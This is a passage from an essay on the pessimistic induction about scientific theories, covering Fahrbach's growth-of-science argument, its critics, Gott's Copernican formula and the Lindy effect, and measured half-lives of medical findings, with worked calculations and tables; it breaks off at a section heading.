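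Realists could also avoid probabilities and say that truth is the best explanation of success. Dyck points out that they would then have trouble using Lewis's answer to the pessimist, which was that a few false theories will succeed by chance if there are enough of them. Realists who reject chance as an explanation of success today can hardly use it to explain the success of phlogiston theory.

### Projecting the past frequency

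A careful survey might show how often successful theories of the past were false. Magnus and Callender compare using that rate for present theories with pouring half the balls from one urn into another and then drawing only from the second. Even random draws are evidence about the first urn only if both urns contain the same mixture. Mizrahi's random samples therefore could not have solved this problem even if the dictionaries had been unbiased.

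The error can be large. Suppose the survey finds that two thirds of successful past theories were false, and success is still as strong a test of truth as in the table. The share of successful present theories that are false then depends on the present base rate as follows.

| True theories in the present pool | Successful present theories that are false |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 80% |
| 5% (as in the past) | 67% |
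| 10% | 49% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 10% |

Doubling the share of candidate theories that are true from 5 to 10 per cent is enough to reduce the proportion of successful theories that are false from more than half to slightly less than half. The share of true candidates could also fall, for instance if scientists answer the easy questions first and are left with the hard ones. Fahrbach and other realists argue that it has risen, but the past failure rate is not evidence either way. A change in the strength of the test matters just as much, and the two changes could cancel out.

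Historians can at least check whether such projections would have worked before, by repeating the textbook count for 1850, 1900 and 1950 and comparing the shares of answers that failed within fifty years. If the shares were about the same, that would be some reason to project the rate onto today's textbooks. If they fell steadily, the average would be too pessimistic.

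## The growth of science as a reply

Some realists believe that scientists now choose among better theories than their predecessors did. They need evidence of this change, and many point to how much science has grown. Scientists have done most of their research since the Second World War, and long before then they had abandoned nearly all the theories that pessimists cite. In *How the growth of science ends theory change*, Fahrbach (2009) argues from these two facts that the old failures provide almost no evidence about today's best theories.

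1. For about 300 years, the number of scientists and the number of articles they publish each year have doubled every 15 to 20 years.
2. At least 80 per cent of all scientific work therefore dates from after 1950, and at least 95 per cent from after 1915.
3. More work brings more evidence and more tests, so we should judge a theory's stability by how much work it has survived, not by how many years.
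4. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list during the first 5 per cent of the work.
5. The most successful theories have been stable for the past 50 to 80 years, when scientists did most of the work.
6. The failures on Laudan's list are therefore no reason to expect these theories to fail.

Fahrbach's examples of stable theories are evolution, the periodic table, the conservation of mass-energy and the equation E = mc². He adds more specific claims: that bacteria or viruses cause infectious diseases, that the brain is a net of neurons, that sound consists of waves in air, that there are billions of galaxies and that the earth has had many ice ages. He accepts that scientists have given up many ideas since 1950, but says that practically none were among the most successful theories. He thinks the record supports an optimistic induction, which concludes that the best current theories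 will last.

The third step replaces calendar time with work-weighted time, which measures a period by how much research scientists did in it. If the amount of work doubles every 20 years, the last two decades are as long in work-weighted time as all of earlier history.

### Deriving the percentages

Suppose that the number of articles published each year doubles every d years. The total number ever published then doubles every d years too. If n is the number of doublings between some past year and the present, the total in that past year was 1/2ⁿ of the present total. The share of all work done since then is

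r = 1 − 1/2ⁿ

With a doubling time of 20 years, the 60 years from 1950 to 2010 contain three doublings, so r is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5 per cent. The result is not very sensitive to the doubling time, for which Fahrbach regards 22 years as an upper limit.

| Doubling time | Share of work up to 2010 done since 1950 | Share done since 1915 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 94% | 99% |
| 20 years | 88% | 96% |
| 22 years | 85% | 95% |

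Fahrbach checks these percentages against estimates of the number of articles published. Scientists had published about 3 million by 1915 and between 60 and 80 million by 2010, so at most 5 per cent date from before 1915. At most 15 million date from before 1950, which is less than a fifth of 80 million.

The growth has continued. *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) counts almost 80 million papers from 1963 to 2023 in the Web of Science, a large index of journals. If we add Fahrbach's 15 million for the years before 1950, about 84 per cent of the total dates from after 1950, even if we ignore everything from 1950 to 1962. Between 2000 and 2021 the number of papers grew by 5.5 per cent a year, doubling about every 13 years. In a group of countries that produces over 90 per cent of the world's papers, the number of university researchers took about 21 years to double.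 Output fell by 5 per cent in 2023, but Tijssen and colleagues blame the pandemic and expect growth to resume.

### Six revolutions a year

Fahrbach also works out what would happen if theories kept failing at the old rate per article. Between 1600 and 1915 physicists changed their theory of light at least four times, while scientists in all fields published about 3 million articles. That is more than one change per million articles. Fahrbach says that scientists now publish more than 6 million articles a year, so at the old rate there should be more than six revolutions a year, or one every two months, but nothing like this happens.

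The figure of 6 million articles a year seems too high. If the total number of articles had reached 60 to 80 million by 2010 and was doubling every 15 to 20 years, scientists were publishing 2 to 4 million a year, which implies three to five revolutions a year. But Fahrbach compares the changes in one field with the articles from every field. We should therefore expect three to five revolutions a year in the theory of light alone, and many more in science as a whole.

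This calculation refutes the idea that theories fail at a constant rate per article, but a pessimist can instead say that they fail at a constant rate per year. Four changes in 315 years is about one every 79 years. If changes come at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 80 years from 1930 to 2010 is e^(−80/79), or about 36 per cent, so it is not surprising that physicists kept the same basic theory of light over that period.

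Stability in several fields at once is more surprising. Fahrbach points out that the theories that replaced phlogiston, caloric, the crystalline spheres, electrical effluvia and circular inertia have all lasted for decades. If each of these five fields had kept changing as often as the theory of light, and independently of the others, the chance that all five would go 80 years without a change of theory would be about 0.6 per cent. This is better evidence than Fahrbach's list of stable theories, because he chose those theories knowing that they had survived, whereas Laudan chose these fields because a theory in each had failed.

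### What a scientist could have said in 1900

Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, objects that earlier generations could have made the same sort of argument for their own theories, many of which scientists later discarded. Wray considers it hubris to think that today's theories are immune to replacement.

The mathematics supports Wray, because r depends on the number of doublings and not on the date, so under exponential growth most work is always recent. With a doubling time of 20 years, scientists in 2009 could say that 87 per cent of all work had been done in the past 59 years, since 1950. A scientist in 1900 could have said the same about the 59 years since 1841, and could have added that chemists gave up phlogiston during the first 5 per cent of all work done by then, which ended in about 1814. Yet within thirty years physicists had abandoned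 both the ether and absolute time.

Fahrbach's argument also requires the best theories to have been stable during the recent period, which would have been harder to claim in 1900. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* only 41 years earlier, and the germ theory of disease had been widely accepted for about 20 years. A general period of stability could not have begun before about 1880, so it would have covered only half of the work done by 1900.

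The present record also has an exception, because geologists' theories of fixed continents, which Laudan counted as successful, lasted until the 1960s. If they were among the best theories of their time, the current period of general stability began in about 1965 and covered 79 per cent of all scientific work up to 2010. Fahrbach allows for one or two exceptions, and 79 per cent is still more than half, but the contrast with 1900 is weaker than his figure of 95 per cent suggests.

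### Degrees of success

In 2017 Fahrbach answered Wray by considering how much evidence each generation had, not what share of it was recent. Scientists had published about 2 million articles by 1900 and 30 to 40 times as many by 2010. Fahrbach argues that our best theories are now highly successful because they have passed a huge variety of tests or some extremely precise ones. In his view, nearly every abandoned theory was only moderately successful.

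He gives examples of both kinds of test. Every new chemical substance is a small test of the periodic table, since it might have turned out not to consist of the known elements. By 2013 chemists had registered 75 million substances. In 2005 physicists confirmed E = mc² to within 0.00004 per cent, in a test 55 times as accurate as the best previous one, from 1991.

Fahrbach admits that more data does not always produce a more successful theory. Economists have vast amounts of data but no very successful theory for large parts of their subject. Psychologists have run countless experiments, but the results support many small theories instead of one large one. Scientists also rarely set out to test a theory they already accept, though Fahrbach replies that they often test it in passing. For example, geologists use satellite positioning to measure how fast the earth's plates are moving, and the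 same measurements would show if the plates were not moving at all. The growth of science therefore adds support for theories broad enough to be involved in much of the new research, but little for the rest.

Fahrbach also accuses his critics of begging the question. The scientist of 1900 was wrong because theories failed after 1900. To infer that we are wrong too, we have to assume that theories will keep failing in the same way, which is what the pessimist is trying to prove.

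That is a fair reply, but it leaves open how much success is enough. If science keeps growing at the same rate, work done before 2010 will be only the first 5 per cent of all work done by 2100, and a scientist then may call our best theories moderately successful. Fahrbach answers that whether a body of evidence supports a theory cannot depend on who is looking at it. He concedes that no agreed theory of confirmation specifies how much evidence is enough, so he relies on intuition and argues that the burden of proof is on the pessimist. This may be enough to win a debate, but a Bayesian still has to give the catch-all hypothesis some probability.

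### The exception for fundamental physics

Fahrbach leaves fundamental physics out of his argument. One reason is that some of its theories may make exactly the same predictions as their rivals, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics do, so no evidence could decide between them. Another is that quantum theory and relativity are both extremely successful but contradict each other. If they cannot both be approximately true, then a theory can have the highest degree of success and still be false.

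Mechanics shows how much depends on this exception. By 1900 physicists had used Newton's laws for 213 years. If scientific work doubled every 20 years, more than 99.9 per cent of all the work done up to then was done in that period. Newton's theory was precise and applied to everything from pendulums to planets, yet relativity and quantum mechanics replaced it within thirty years. By comparison, Fahrbach calculates that evolution has been the dominant theory for 99 per cent of all the biologists who have ever worked. Realists may not count Newton's theory as a failure, but its history shows that scientists can replace a theory that has survived nearly all the scientific work done so far.

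Excluding fundamental physics also fits poorly with the rest of Fahrbach's argument. His calculation of six revolutions a year uses the failure rate of theories of light, which is a subject of fundamental physics, and his list of stable theories includes E = mc², which comes from relativity. The growth of science is little help to a Bayesian who wants a catch-all probability for theories of gravity or matter.

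### Absolute and relative inductions

Seungbae Park (2019), in *The Absolute and Relative Pessimistic Inductions*, separates two arguments that are often conflated in the dispute. The absolute induction is the familiar inference from the failure of successful past theories to the failure of today's. A realist can answer that today's theories are more successful. The relative induction takes this into account. Its premise is that earlier theories were also more successful than their predecessors and scientists abandoned them anyway, and its conclusion is that such an advantage does not protect a theory from being abandoned. Park finds the relative induction in Wray, who wrote that "what looks new to us will not look so new to our offspring."

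Park thinks that both arguments fail for the same reason. If "earlier theories" means those that scientists gave up before the twentieth century, they did fail, but they were too unlike current theories to be much evidence about whether those will fail. If it means theories that scientists accepted during the twentieth century, they were similar enough, but most of them have not failed. Park compares this with a disease spreading through a community. A twenty-year-old should worry much more if it has infected people up to the age of eighteen than if it has infected only children up to the age of five.

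A pessimist might reply that each theory is only slightly more successful than the one before, so there is no point at which failures should stop. Park answers that a small increase can be decisive. Water doesn't boil at 98°C or 99°C, but it would be a mistake to infer that it won't boil at 100°C.

The kettle example shows only that the relative induction could fail. We know water's boiling point because we have seen water boil, but nobody has independently checked how successful a theory must be before it stops failing. Park's claim about twentieth-century theories is also weaker than it looks, because the record is right-censored. A theory from 1990 has survived for only a few decades, and many theories on Laudan's list lasted longer.

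### Better methods

Roush offers a different reason for treating the present as special. People's reliability depends on their methods, and scientific methods have changed. In Roush's example, a man who has jumped from the top of a 60-storey building says "So far, so good" as he passes the 40th floor. He is reasoning by simple induction from the floors he has already passed. A more careful reasoner would also consider what usually happens to falling objects when they reach the ground. This second method is more reliable because it catches an error that simple induction misses and does not seem to introduce new ones.

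Roush argues that scientists who use control groups, randomisation and computers can avoid mistakes that their predecessors could not. A failure rate from the eighteenth century may therefore not apply today. Roush does not give a new rate, and says we would need detailed studies of which methods scientists used in each period and how well they used them.

However, most of these improvements help scientists to test theories, while the catch-all hypothesis is about theories that nobody has thought of. A randomised trial can show that one drug works better than another, but it cannot identify a drug that no one has considered. If scientists have become much better at testing theories but no better at inventing them, they will make fewer mistakes about the theories they have but may miss the right one as often as before. Better tests would still help indirectly, by exposing problems that prompt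 someone to look for an alternative.

### Do more papers mean more tests?

Fahrbach assumes that the evidence for the best theories grows roughly in proportion to the number of articles, and he leaves testing this assumption to future work. He trusted article counts partly because the numbers of scientists and articles had grown at about the same rate. They no longer do: Tijssen and colleagues find that the number of papers per researcher rose from 2.0 in 2000 to 3.3 in 2021. Researchers may have become more efficient, but they may also just have more places to publish and more opportunities to share credit for a paper.

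Work on transistors raises a similar doubt about counting researchers. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) discusses an estimate that 18 times as many people were doing this research as in 1971, although the density of transistors on a chip was still increasing by about 35 per cent a year. The post questions whether this means each researcher had become 18 times less productive, since the same percentage increase adds far more transistors to a modern chip than to an old one. Similarly, if physicists make a measurement ten times as precise, it is unclear whether to count that as one more test of a theory or as ten times the evidence.

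Suppose that evidence grows only with the square root of the number of articles, so that doubling the evidence takes four times as many articles. With a 20-year doubling time for articles, 65 per cent of the evidence available in 2010 would date from after 1950, instead of 88 per cent. Laudan's failures would fall in the first 19 per cent of the evidence instead of the first 4 per cent. But a constant failure rate per unit of evidence would still imply about 15 changes in the theory of light between 1915 and 2010, far more than there were. Fahrbach's case against a constant rate therefore does not require articles to be an accurate measure of evidence. His optimistic induction requires a much stronger assumption, that recent stability is a sign of truth.

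### Crowded fields

A theory can also be stable because its rivals get no attention. Johan Chu and James Evans studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects for *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). They found that when a field publishes more papers a year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already famous. The list of the most-cited papers changes more slowly, and a new paper has less chance of joining it. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers with too many new papers to read rely on well-known work. They also think so many new ideas compete at once that none gets enough attention to catch on.

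Stability is evidence of truth only if false theories tend not to last. Suppose a theory has a 50 per cent chance of being true, true theories always survive, and false ones have a 5 per cent chance of surviving a given period. If the theory survives, the probability that it is true rises to 95 per cent. But if crowding gives false theories a 50 per cent chance of surviving, that probability rises only to 67 per cent.

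Citations are an imperfect guide to which theories scientists accept. Chemists hardly ever cite Mendeleev, but they all use the periodic table. Crowding also seems unlikely to explain why the periodic table has lasted, since crowding can't make a substance break down into the right elements. It is more worrying when a theory is hard to test directly and researchers can explain away an awkward result.

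### The dispute over disruptiveness

Other researchers have tried to measure how often new work displaces old work. Their usual tool is the CD index, which divides later papers into three groups. Let i be the number that cite a given paper but none of its references, j the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and k the number that cite only the references. The index is

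CD = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

*How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?* (2026) gives an example in which i is 3, j is 2 and k is 1, so the index is 1/6. A value of 1 means that no one who cites the paper also cites the work it was based on, which suggests the paper has made that work obsolete. A value of −1 means that everyone who cites the paper also cites the earlier work.

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that the average disruption index of scientific papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010. If this reflects a real change in science, new papers have become much more likely to build on accepted work than to replace it. That would fit Fahrbach's picture of stable theories, but also Chu and Evans's picture of crowded fields.

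Critics doubt that the decline is real. If a database has no references for a paper, j and k are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this research, Holst and colleagues argued that such papers created the decline. Missing references are common. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found none recorded for 37 per cent of publications in materials science and 79 per cent in the arts, though only 10 per cent in the Web of Science lacked them. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) avoids the problem by calculating the index only for papers with at least one reference.

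Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that the decline in disruptiveness remains significant even with their critics' own data, measure and statistical model. They estimated that the decline is as large as the difference between an average paper and one that won a Nobel prize. In the same year, Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found that the trend nearly vanished once they controlled for other factors. But *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* points out that the steepest fall came before 1995. Petersen and colleagues also left out papers with more than 1,000 citations, which may have excluded some of the most disruptive work.

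Even a real fall in the index might not mean that scientists are replacing fewer ideas. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) notes that k tends to dominate the result. If i is 30, j is 20 and k is 50, the index is 0.1. If a larger literature raises k to 950, the index falls to 0.01, although the people who cite the paper treat it as before. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) finds that the standard calculation also makes American patents look less disruptive than those from other leading countries, and attributes this to distortions in the measurement.

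In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant from year to year while the total number of papers grew enormously. If scientists also replace major theories at a constant rate per year, the replacement rate per article halves each time the annual number of articles doubles. Theories will then look increasingly stable in work-weighted time, even if their chance of lasting another decade has not changed. We would expect this pattern if scientists in a field had found the right theory, but also if the field were too crowded for them to notice a better one.

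## How long an accepted theory can be expected to last

Seungbae Park (2021), in *The Unvirtuous Prediction of the Pessimistic Induction*, objects that pessimists predict new theories will replace our present ones but never say when, so nobody can prove them wrong. We can estimate how much longer something will last from its present age alone in two ways. The Copernican formula assumes that we are observing it at a random moment in its life. The other way relies on the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things to become less likely to end as they get older.

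### The Copernican formula

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He saw no reason to think that his visit came at a special moment in the Wall's history, just as Copernicus had seen no reason to put the earth in a special place. So there was a 50 per cent chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life, when between a quarter and three quarters of that life was over. In that case it would stand for at least another two years and eight months and at most another 24 years. The Wall came down 20 years later, and Gott published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

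The general formula takes only a few steps. Let a be the present age of something and f the unknown time it has left. The share of its life that is already over is r = a/(a + f). If we are looking at a random moment, r is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The thing will last at least t longer if r is no greater than a/(a + t), so

P(lasts at least t longer) = a / (a + t)

There is a 95 per cent chance that r, the fraction of the theory's total lifetime that has already passed, is between 1/40 and 39/40, which means that its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. A theory that scientists have accepted since 1950 is 76 years old in 2026. By this formula, it has an even chance of lasting until 2102 and a 95 per cent chance of lasting between about 2 and 2,964 more years.

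Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports several tests of his formula. One test covered the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his *Nature* paper appeared. By 2003, 312 of the cases could be decided, and the 95 per cent interval was right for 295 of them. But these intervals are so wide that outcomes rarely fall outside them. For Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days, the formula gave between 3 and 4,953 more days. Gott used the constitution and the record of earlier presidents to narrow this to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton left after 2,795.

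### What the formula leaves out

The physicist Carlton Caves criticized the formula in two papers. One of them, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), gives the example of a prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and who wakes to find that it has been running for 20. The formula puts the chance of at least ten more minutes at two in three, but the prisoner knows that exactly ten remain. Bostrom makes the same objection in *The Doomsday Argument* with the example of a terrorist who is going to blow up Stonehenge that night, and who should obviously not estimate its future from its age.

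Caves also found 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten years old, and he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By Gott's formula, Gott could expect to win $3,000. He declined. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008), a second paper, reports that all six dogs had died. Gott answered that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that the 95 per cent interval would be correct for at least 22 of the 24.

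Caves accepts that about half the dogs alive at any moment are in the first half of their lives. It does not follow that a particular twelve-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. Once we know its age, we should start with what we know about how long dogs live, discard every lifespan shorter than twelve years, and rescale the rest. If Q(T) is the share of such things that last at least T, then

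P(lasts at least t longer) = Q(a + t) / Q(a)

This equals Gott's formula only if Q(T) is proportional to 1/T, so that half of the things that reach any age go on to reach twice that age. Such a distribution is scale-free, meaning it looks the same whether we measure in days or centuries. Caves thinks the formula is the best available when we can't identify a typical length of time for the subject, but he thinks we usually can. For human institutions, he suggests a generation, or about 30 years.

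Gott's reply about the dogs limits how well his formula applies to theories, because philosophers do not choose the theories they argue about at random. They choose ones such as the periodic table and evolution, which are well known partly because they have lasted so long. These theories are therefore more like the six old dogs than like the whole group.

Caves's formula requires the lifetimes of past theories. Fahrbach mentions the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's suggestion that pessimists should project the mean survival time of theories in a field. If theories fail at random at the old rate for theories of light, about once every 79 years, a theory of any age has a 78 per cent chance (e^(−20/79)) of lasting another 20 years. Gott's formula gives almost the same figure, 79 per cent, for a theory from 1950, but the agreement is a coincidence, since it gives only 33 per cent for a theory ten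 years old.

### The Bayesian defence

The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland think Caves attacked a claim Gott did not make, since Gott says that data on lifetimes should override his formula. The philosopher Elliott Sober held that we should not predict how long something will last without data on how long such things last. Monton and Kierland find this hard to accept in an example from their *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), in which a visitor who knows nothing about geysers finds one that has been shooting for ten minutes and another that has been shooting for years. The visitor would be surprised if the second stopped just then, but not if the first did.

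Their defence starts with a prior probability for the total duration T that is proportional to 1/T. This is the only prior that leaves the visitor's predictions unchanged when minutes become years. The visitor is equally likely to arrive at any point while the geyser is shooting, so the likelihood of finding it at age a is also proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two gives a probability proportional to 1/T² for every T longer than a. Adding up the probabilities beyond a + t gives a/(a + t) as the probability that the geyser lasts at least another t, as Gott said.

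Caves objects that long-lived geysers are more likely to be shooting when the visitor arrives. This adds a factor of T, which cancels the likelihood and leaves the visitor with the original prior. Monton and Kierland answer that the prior can describe the geysers that are shooting now, in which case it already includes the factor. Caves shows that Gott's formula follows from that assumption, so the two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about when someone knows little enough to use the formula.

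Monton and Kierland admit that we seldom are. They mainly defend the weaker claim that in many circumstances an older thing can be expected to last longer. A couple married for decades will probably stay together longer than a couple married for a few weeks, even though Gott's formula gives absurd figures for both. People past infancy, however, can expect fewer remaining years the older they are. Our prior knowledge determines whether we should infer a longer or shorter future from greater age.

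They also warn against applying the formula to observations made at special moments. Wedding guests, for example, can't use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because they came to see it begin. A similar problem can arise with theories, because people often ask how long a theory will last when it has just won acceptance or run into trouble, and neither is a random moment in its history.

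### The Lindy effect

For theories, we can define the Lindy effect as a hazard of replacement that falls the longer a theory has been accepted. The hazard is the chance per year that scientists replace a theory they still accept. The name comes from Lindy's, a delicatessen near Broadway where the journalist Albert Goldman heard a rule about the careers of television comedians. Goldman described the rule in 1964, and the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned it into a law about things that can be expected to last as long again as they already have.

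The usual mathematical model is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of theories that survive to age T is

S(T) = (m / T)^α

where m is the shortest possible lifetime and α is a positive number. As the blog post *the lindy effect* (2012) notes, the hazard is then a constant divided by the age. The constant is α, so a theory's chance of lasting at least t longer is [a/(a + t)]^α, which is Gott's formula if α is 1. In that case a theory has a hazard of about 10 per cent a year at age ten and 1.3 per cent at age 76.

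Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that "as long again" can mean the average time remaining or the median, which half of such things will exceed. The two meanings require different values of α, and the choice matters for a theory from 1950.

| Value of α | Time a theory can be expected to last | Chance that a 76-year-old theory lasts 20 more years |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | Median is three times its age | 89% |
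| 1 | Median equals its age | 79% |
| 2 | Average equals its age | 63% |

Ord shows that the Lindy effect can arise without anything growing sturdier. The essayist Nassim Taleb, who made the effect famous, explains it by saying that some things grow sturdier as they survive shocks. Suppose that half of a group of new theories each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in any year, and the other half a 1 per cent chance. The average chance of failing starts at 5.5 per cent a year. After fifty years nearly all the fragile theories have failed, and the survivors' average is about 1.1 per cent, although no theory has become safer.

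The same thing happens if we have a single theory and don't know its hazard. If the hazard is constant, and we think it equally likely to be anything between 0 and K, the theory's chance of surviving for a time t is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

For long times this is close to 1/(Kt), which again gives Gott's formula. The theory's survival has changed our estimate of the hazard without changing the hazard itself. Ord finds that the effect persists even if the hazard increases as a power of time, such as its square, but not if it increases exponentially, as an adult human's risk of dying roughly does with age.

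Ord also explains why the formula can pass Gott's tests and still be a poor guide. If every theory lasted exactly 100 years, and every year someone predicted that each theory would last as long again as it already had, half of the predictions would be too short and half too long, as they should be. But a 95-year-old theory would be forecast to last 95 more years when it had only five left.

*Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* (2025) says that an old theory that is still dominant is more likely to remain so than a new one, a pattern known as the Lindy effect. It treats scientific revolutions as improbable, but it does not measure how long theories last. The nearest measurement is in *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), which studies knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things. In the model that fits its data best, the hazard that a newer fact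 will supersede an old one rises to a peak and then falls for most of the observed range of ages. This is a Lindy effect for database entries, which may be a poor guide to theories.

### Two clocks

So far we have measured a theory's age in years, but Fahrbach, in defending current theories, measures it by the work they have survived. Predictions of how long humanity will last provide a precedent for changing the unit. Gott used the age of our species to predict that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Bostrom argues that we should instead use a "population clock" that advances by one unit with each human birth, because most people live when the population is large. About 60 billion people have been born so far. If the population levels off at 12 billion and people live for 80 years, the formula gives a 75 per cent chance that humanity will end within 1,200 years.

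The same change makes a large difference to theories. The figures here are a new calculation, not Gott's or Fahrbach's. A theory accepted since 1950 has a 76/96, or about 79 per cent, chance of lasting another 20 years if its age is measured by the calendar. If the total amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, it has doubled 3.8 times since 1950. With the total so far set at 1, the theory has survived 1 − 1/2^3.8, or 0.93, of that work. The next 20 years would bring as much work as all of the past, so the theory's chance of surviving them would be 0.93/(0.93 + 1), or about 48 per cent.

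| Accepted since | Chance of 20 more years, by the calendar | Share of all work survived | Chance of 20 more years, by work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 90% | 99.8% | 50% |
| 1950 | 79% | 93% | 48% |
| 2006 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 2016 | 33% | 29% | 23% |

Measuring time by the amount of work done, instead of in years, makes a theory's past record look more impressive. It also lowers the theory's estimated chance of surviving the coming decades, because each decade brings far more work than the last. A realist who uses this measure to defend a theory's record should also use it to forecast the theory's survival. The theory from 1950 has a 43 per cent chance of surviving the next century if time is measured in years, but only 3 per cent if it is measured by work.

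By this measure, great age barely raises a theory's chance of lasting. A theory can't have survived more than all the work ever done, so its chance of lasting another 20 years is never above one half. The theory from 1850 is a century older than the one from 1950, but its chance is only two percentage points higher. This is Ord's exponential case, in which the hazard per unit of work is constant and the amount of work grows exponentially, so the hazard per year also grows exponentially and the Lindy effect disappears for old theories.

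The 48 per cent figure assumes that science keeps growing. If the amount of work done each year stayed at its present level, the chance would be 57 per cent. If science keeps growing but a theory's exposure to tests grows only with the square root of the work done, the chance would be 64 per cent.

### Theories that may never fail

Forecasts based on the amount of scientific work done would have been poor in the past. Scientists did about 15 times as much work from 1930 to 2010 as in all the years before, so such a forecast would have given even the oldest theory at most a 1 in 16 chance of surviving the period. If Fahrbach's five stable successors to theories such as phlogiston and caloric all lasted the whole period, and their fates were independent, the forecast would have given that outcome a chance of about one in a million. A forecast based on calendar years would have given five theories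 that were each 80 years old in 1930 about a 3 per cent chance of all surviving.

I think the main fault is the assumption in Gott's formula that nothing lasts forever, as the chance of survival falls towards zero as t increases. That is reasonable for walls and dogs, but a realist believes that some theories are right and that scientists may never have a reason to replace them, so applying the formula to every theory means assuming that the realist is wrong.

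Caves's method can avoid this by giving some of the prior probability to lasting forever. Suppose that half of the theories accepted for ten years are true and permanent, and that the false ones follow Gott's formula. If we measure age by the calendar, a false theory accepted in 1950 and still accepted in 1960 had a 10/76 chance of lasting until 2026, or about 13 per cent. The probability that a theory is true therefore rises from 50 to 88 per cent if it did last. If we measure age by work, a false theory's chance of lasting was only about 3 per cent, so a theory that lasted is 97 per cent likely to be true. These results are favourable to current theories, but they depend on the assumption that half were true to begin with, which we cannot establish from the theories' ages.

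### Acceptance without truth

They also depend on false theories being at risk of replacement. *Lindy's Law and the Longevity of Scientific Theories* cites a history of blood tests for the claim that the theory of the four humours thrived for two millennia. Near the end of that period, Gott's formula would have given the theory a 95 per cent chance of lasting another century. That might have been a sensible forecast of what physicians would believe, but it would have been no reason to think the theory was true.

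A field may also stop testing its theories. Researchers may regard the question as settled, or have no instrument that could settle it, and go on publishing papers that take the theory for granted. Suppose scientists accepted a theory in 1950, tested it along with their other theories until 1970, and have not tested it since. About 93 per cent of all scientific work has been done since 1950, but only about 7 per cent was done while the theory was being tested. If scientists began testing it again as thoroughly as before, the work-weighted formula would give it about a 7 per cent chance of surviving the next 20 years. If they never do, it may remain in the textbooks indefinitely, whether or not it is true.

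## How often published findings are overturned

Researchers have measured how often later work overturns individual findings, such as the claim that a drug prevents heart attacks, but nobody has measured the lifetimes of a fair sample of scientific theories. Most of these measurements come from medicine, where several teams often test the same treatment. The rates vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as overturning a finding.

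### The half-life of a conclusion

Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, collected 474 conclusions about hepatitis and cirrhosis from articles published between 1945 and 1999. Six liver specialists, who did not know the date, authors or method of any article, judged 60 per cent of the conclusions to be still true, 19 per cent obsolete but not false, and 21 per cent false. Poynard and colleagues counted both obsolete and false conclusions as failures and estimated a half-life of 45 years, the time it takes for half of all conclusions to fail.

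If conclusions of every age are equally likely to fail in a given year, a half-life of h years corresponds to a yearly rate of

λ = ln 2 / h

With h at 45, λ is 0.693/45, so about 1.5 per cent of the conclusions still standing fail each year.

The data do not fit a constant rate very well. Poynard, Thabut and colleagues updated the judgements in 2009 and got the same half-life (*Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, 2010). At a constant rate, 73 per cent of conclusions would survive for 20 years and 54 per cent for 40. In the update, the shares were 85 and 52 per cent, so conclusions failed at about 0.8 per cent a year in their first two decades and 2.5 per cent a year in the next two. They failed faster as they aged, which is the opposite of the Lindy effect. At 50 years, a constant rate would leave 46 per cent, but only 26 per cent survived in the original study, according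 to Clough's *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*.

Some of this pattern may come from how the original study dated failures. It treated every failed conclusion as if it had lasted until 2000, so one published in 1950 and abandoned in 1960 counted as lasting 50 years. For the update, Poynard and colleagues estimated when each conclusion had failed, and the half-life hardly changed. In 2002, conclusions from meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, had seemed much less durable than those from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. In the update, this difference was no longer significant.

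*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper about false positives that scientists produce with generative AI, uses the same exponential formula to describe how fast a research community corrects its mistakes. The paper presents the formula as an assumption and allows for a share of findings that nobody ever checks, which have no half-life.

The half-life also depends on counting obsolete conclusions as failures. In the update, 100 of the 190 failures were false and the other 90 were merely obsolete. If those proportions held throughout, only about 0.8 per cent of conclusions became false each year, and the half-life would be about 85 years if only false conclusions counted as failures.

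An earlier study of the surgical literature also found a half-life of 45 years. According to The Rheumatologist's *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong*, John Hall and Cameron Platell read abstracts from a surgical journal for the years 1935 to 1994 and estimated that the literature lost 0.75 per cent of its truth a year. A constant rate of 0.75 per cent would give a half-life of 92 years. The 45-year figure is consistent with a loss of 0.75 percentage points a year if only about 84 per cent of the newest statements were true. Anyone using a published half-life therefore needs to know whether it assumes a linear or an exponential decline.

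### Famous trials

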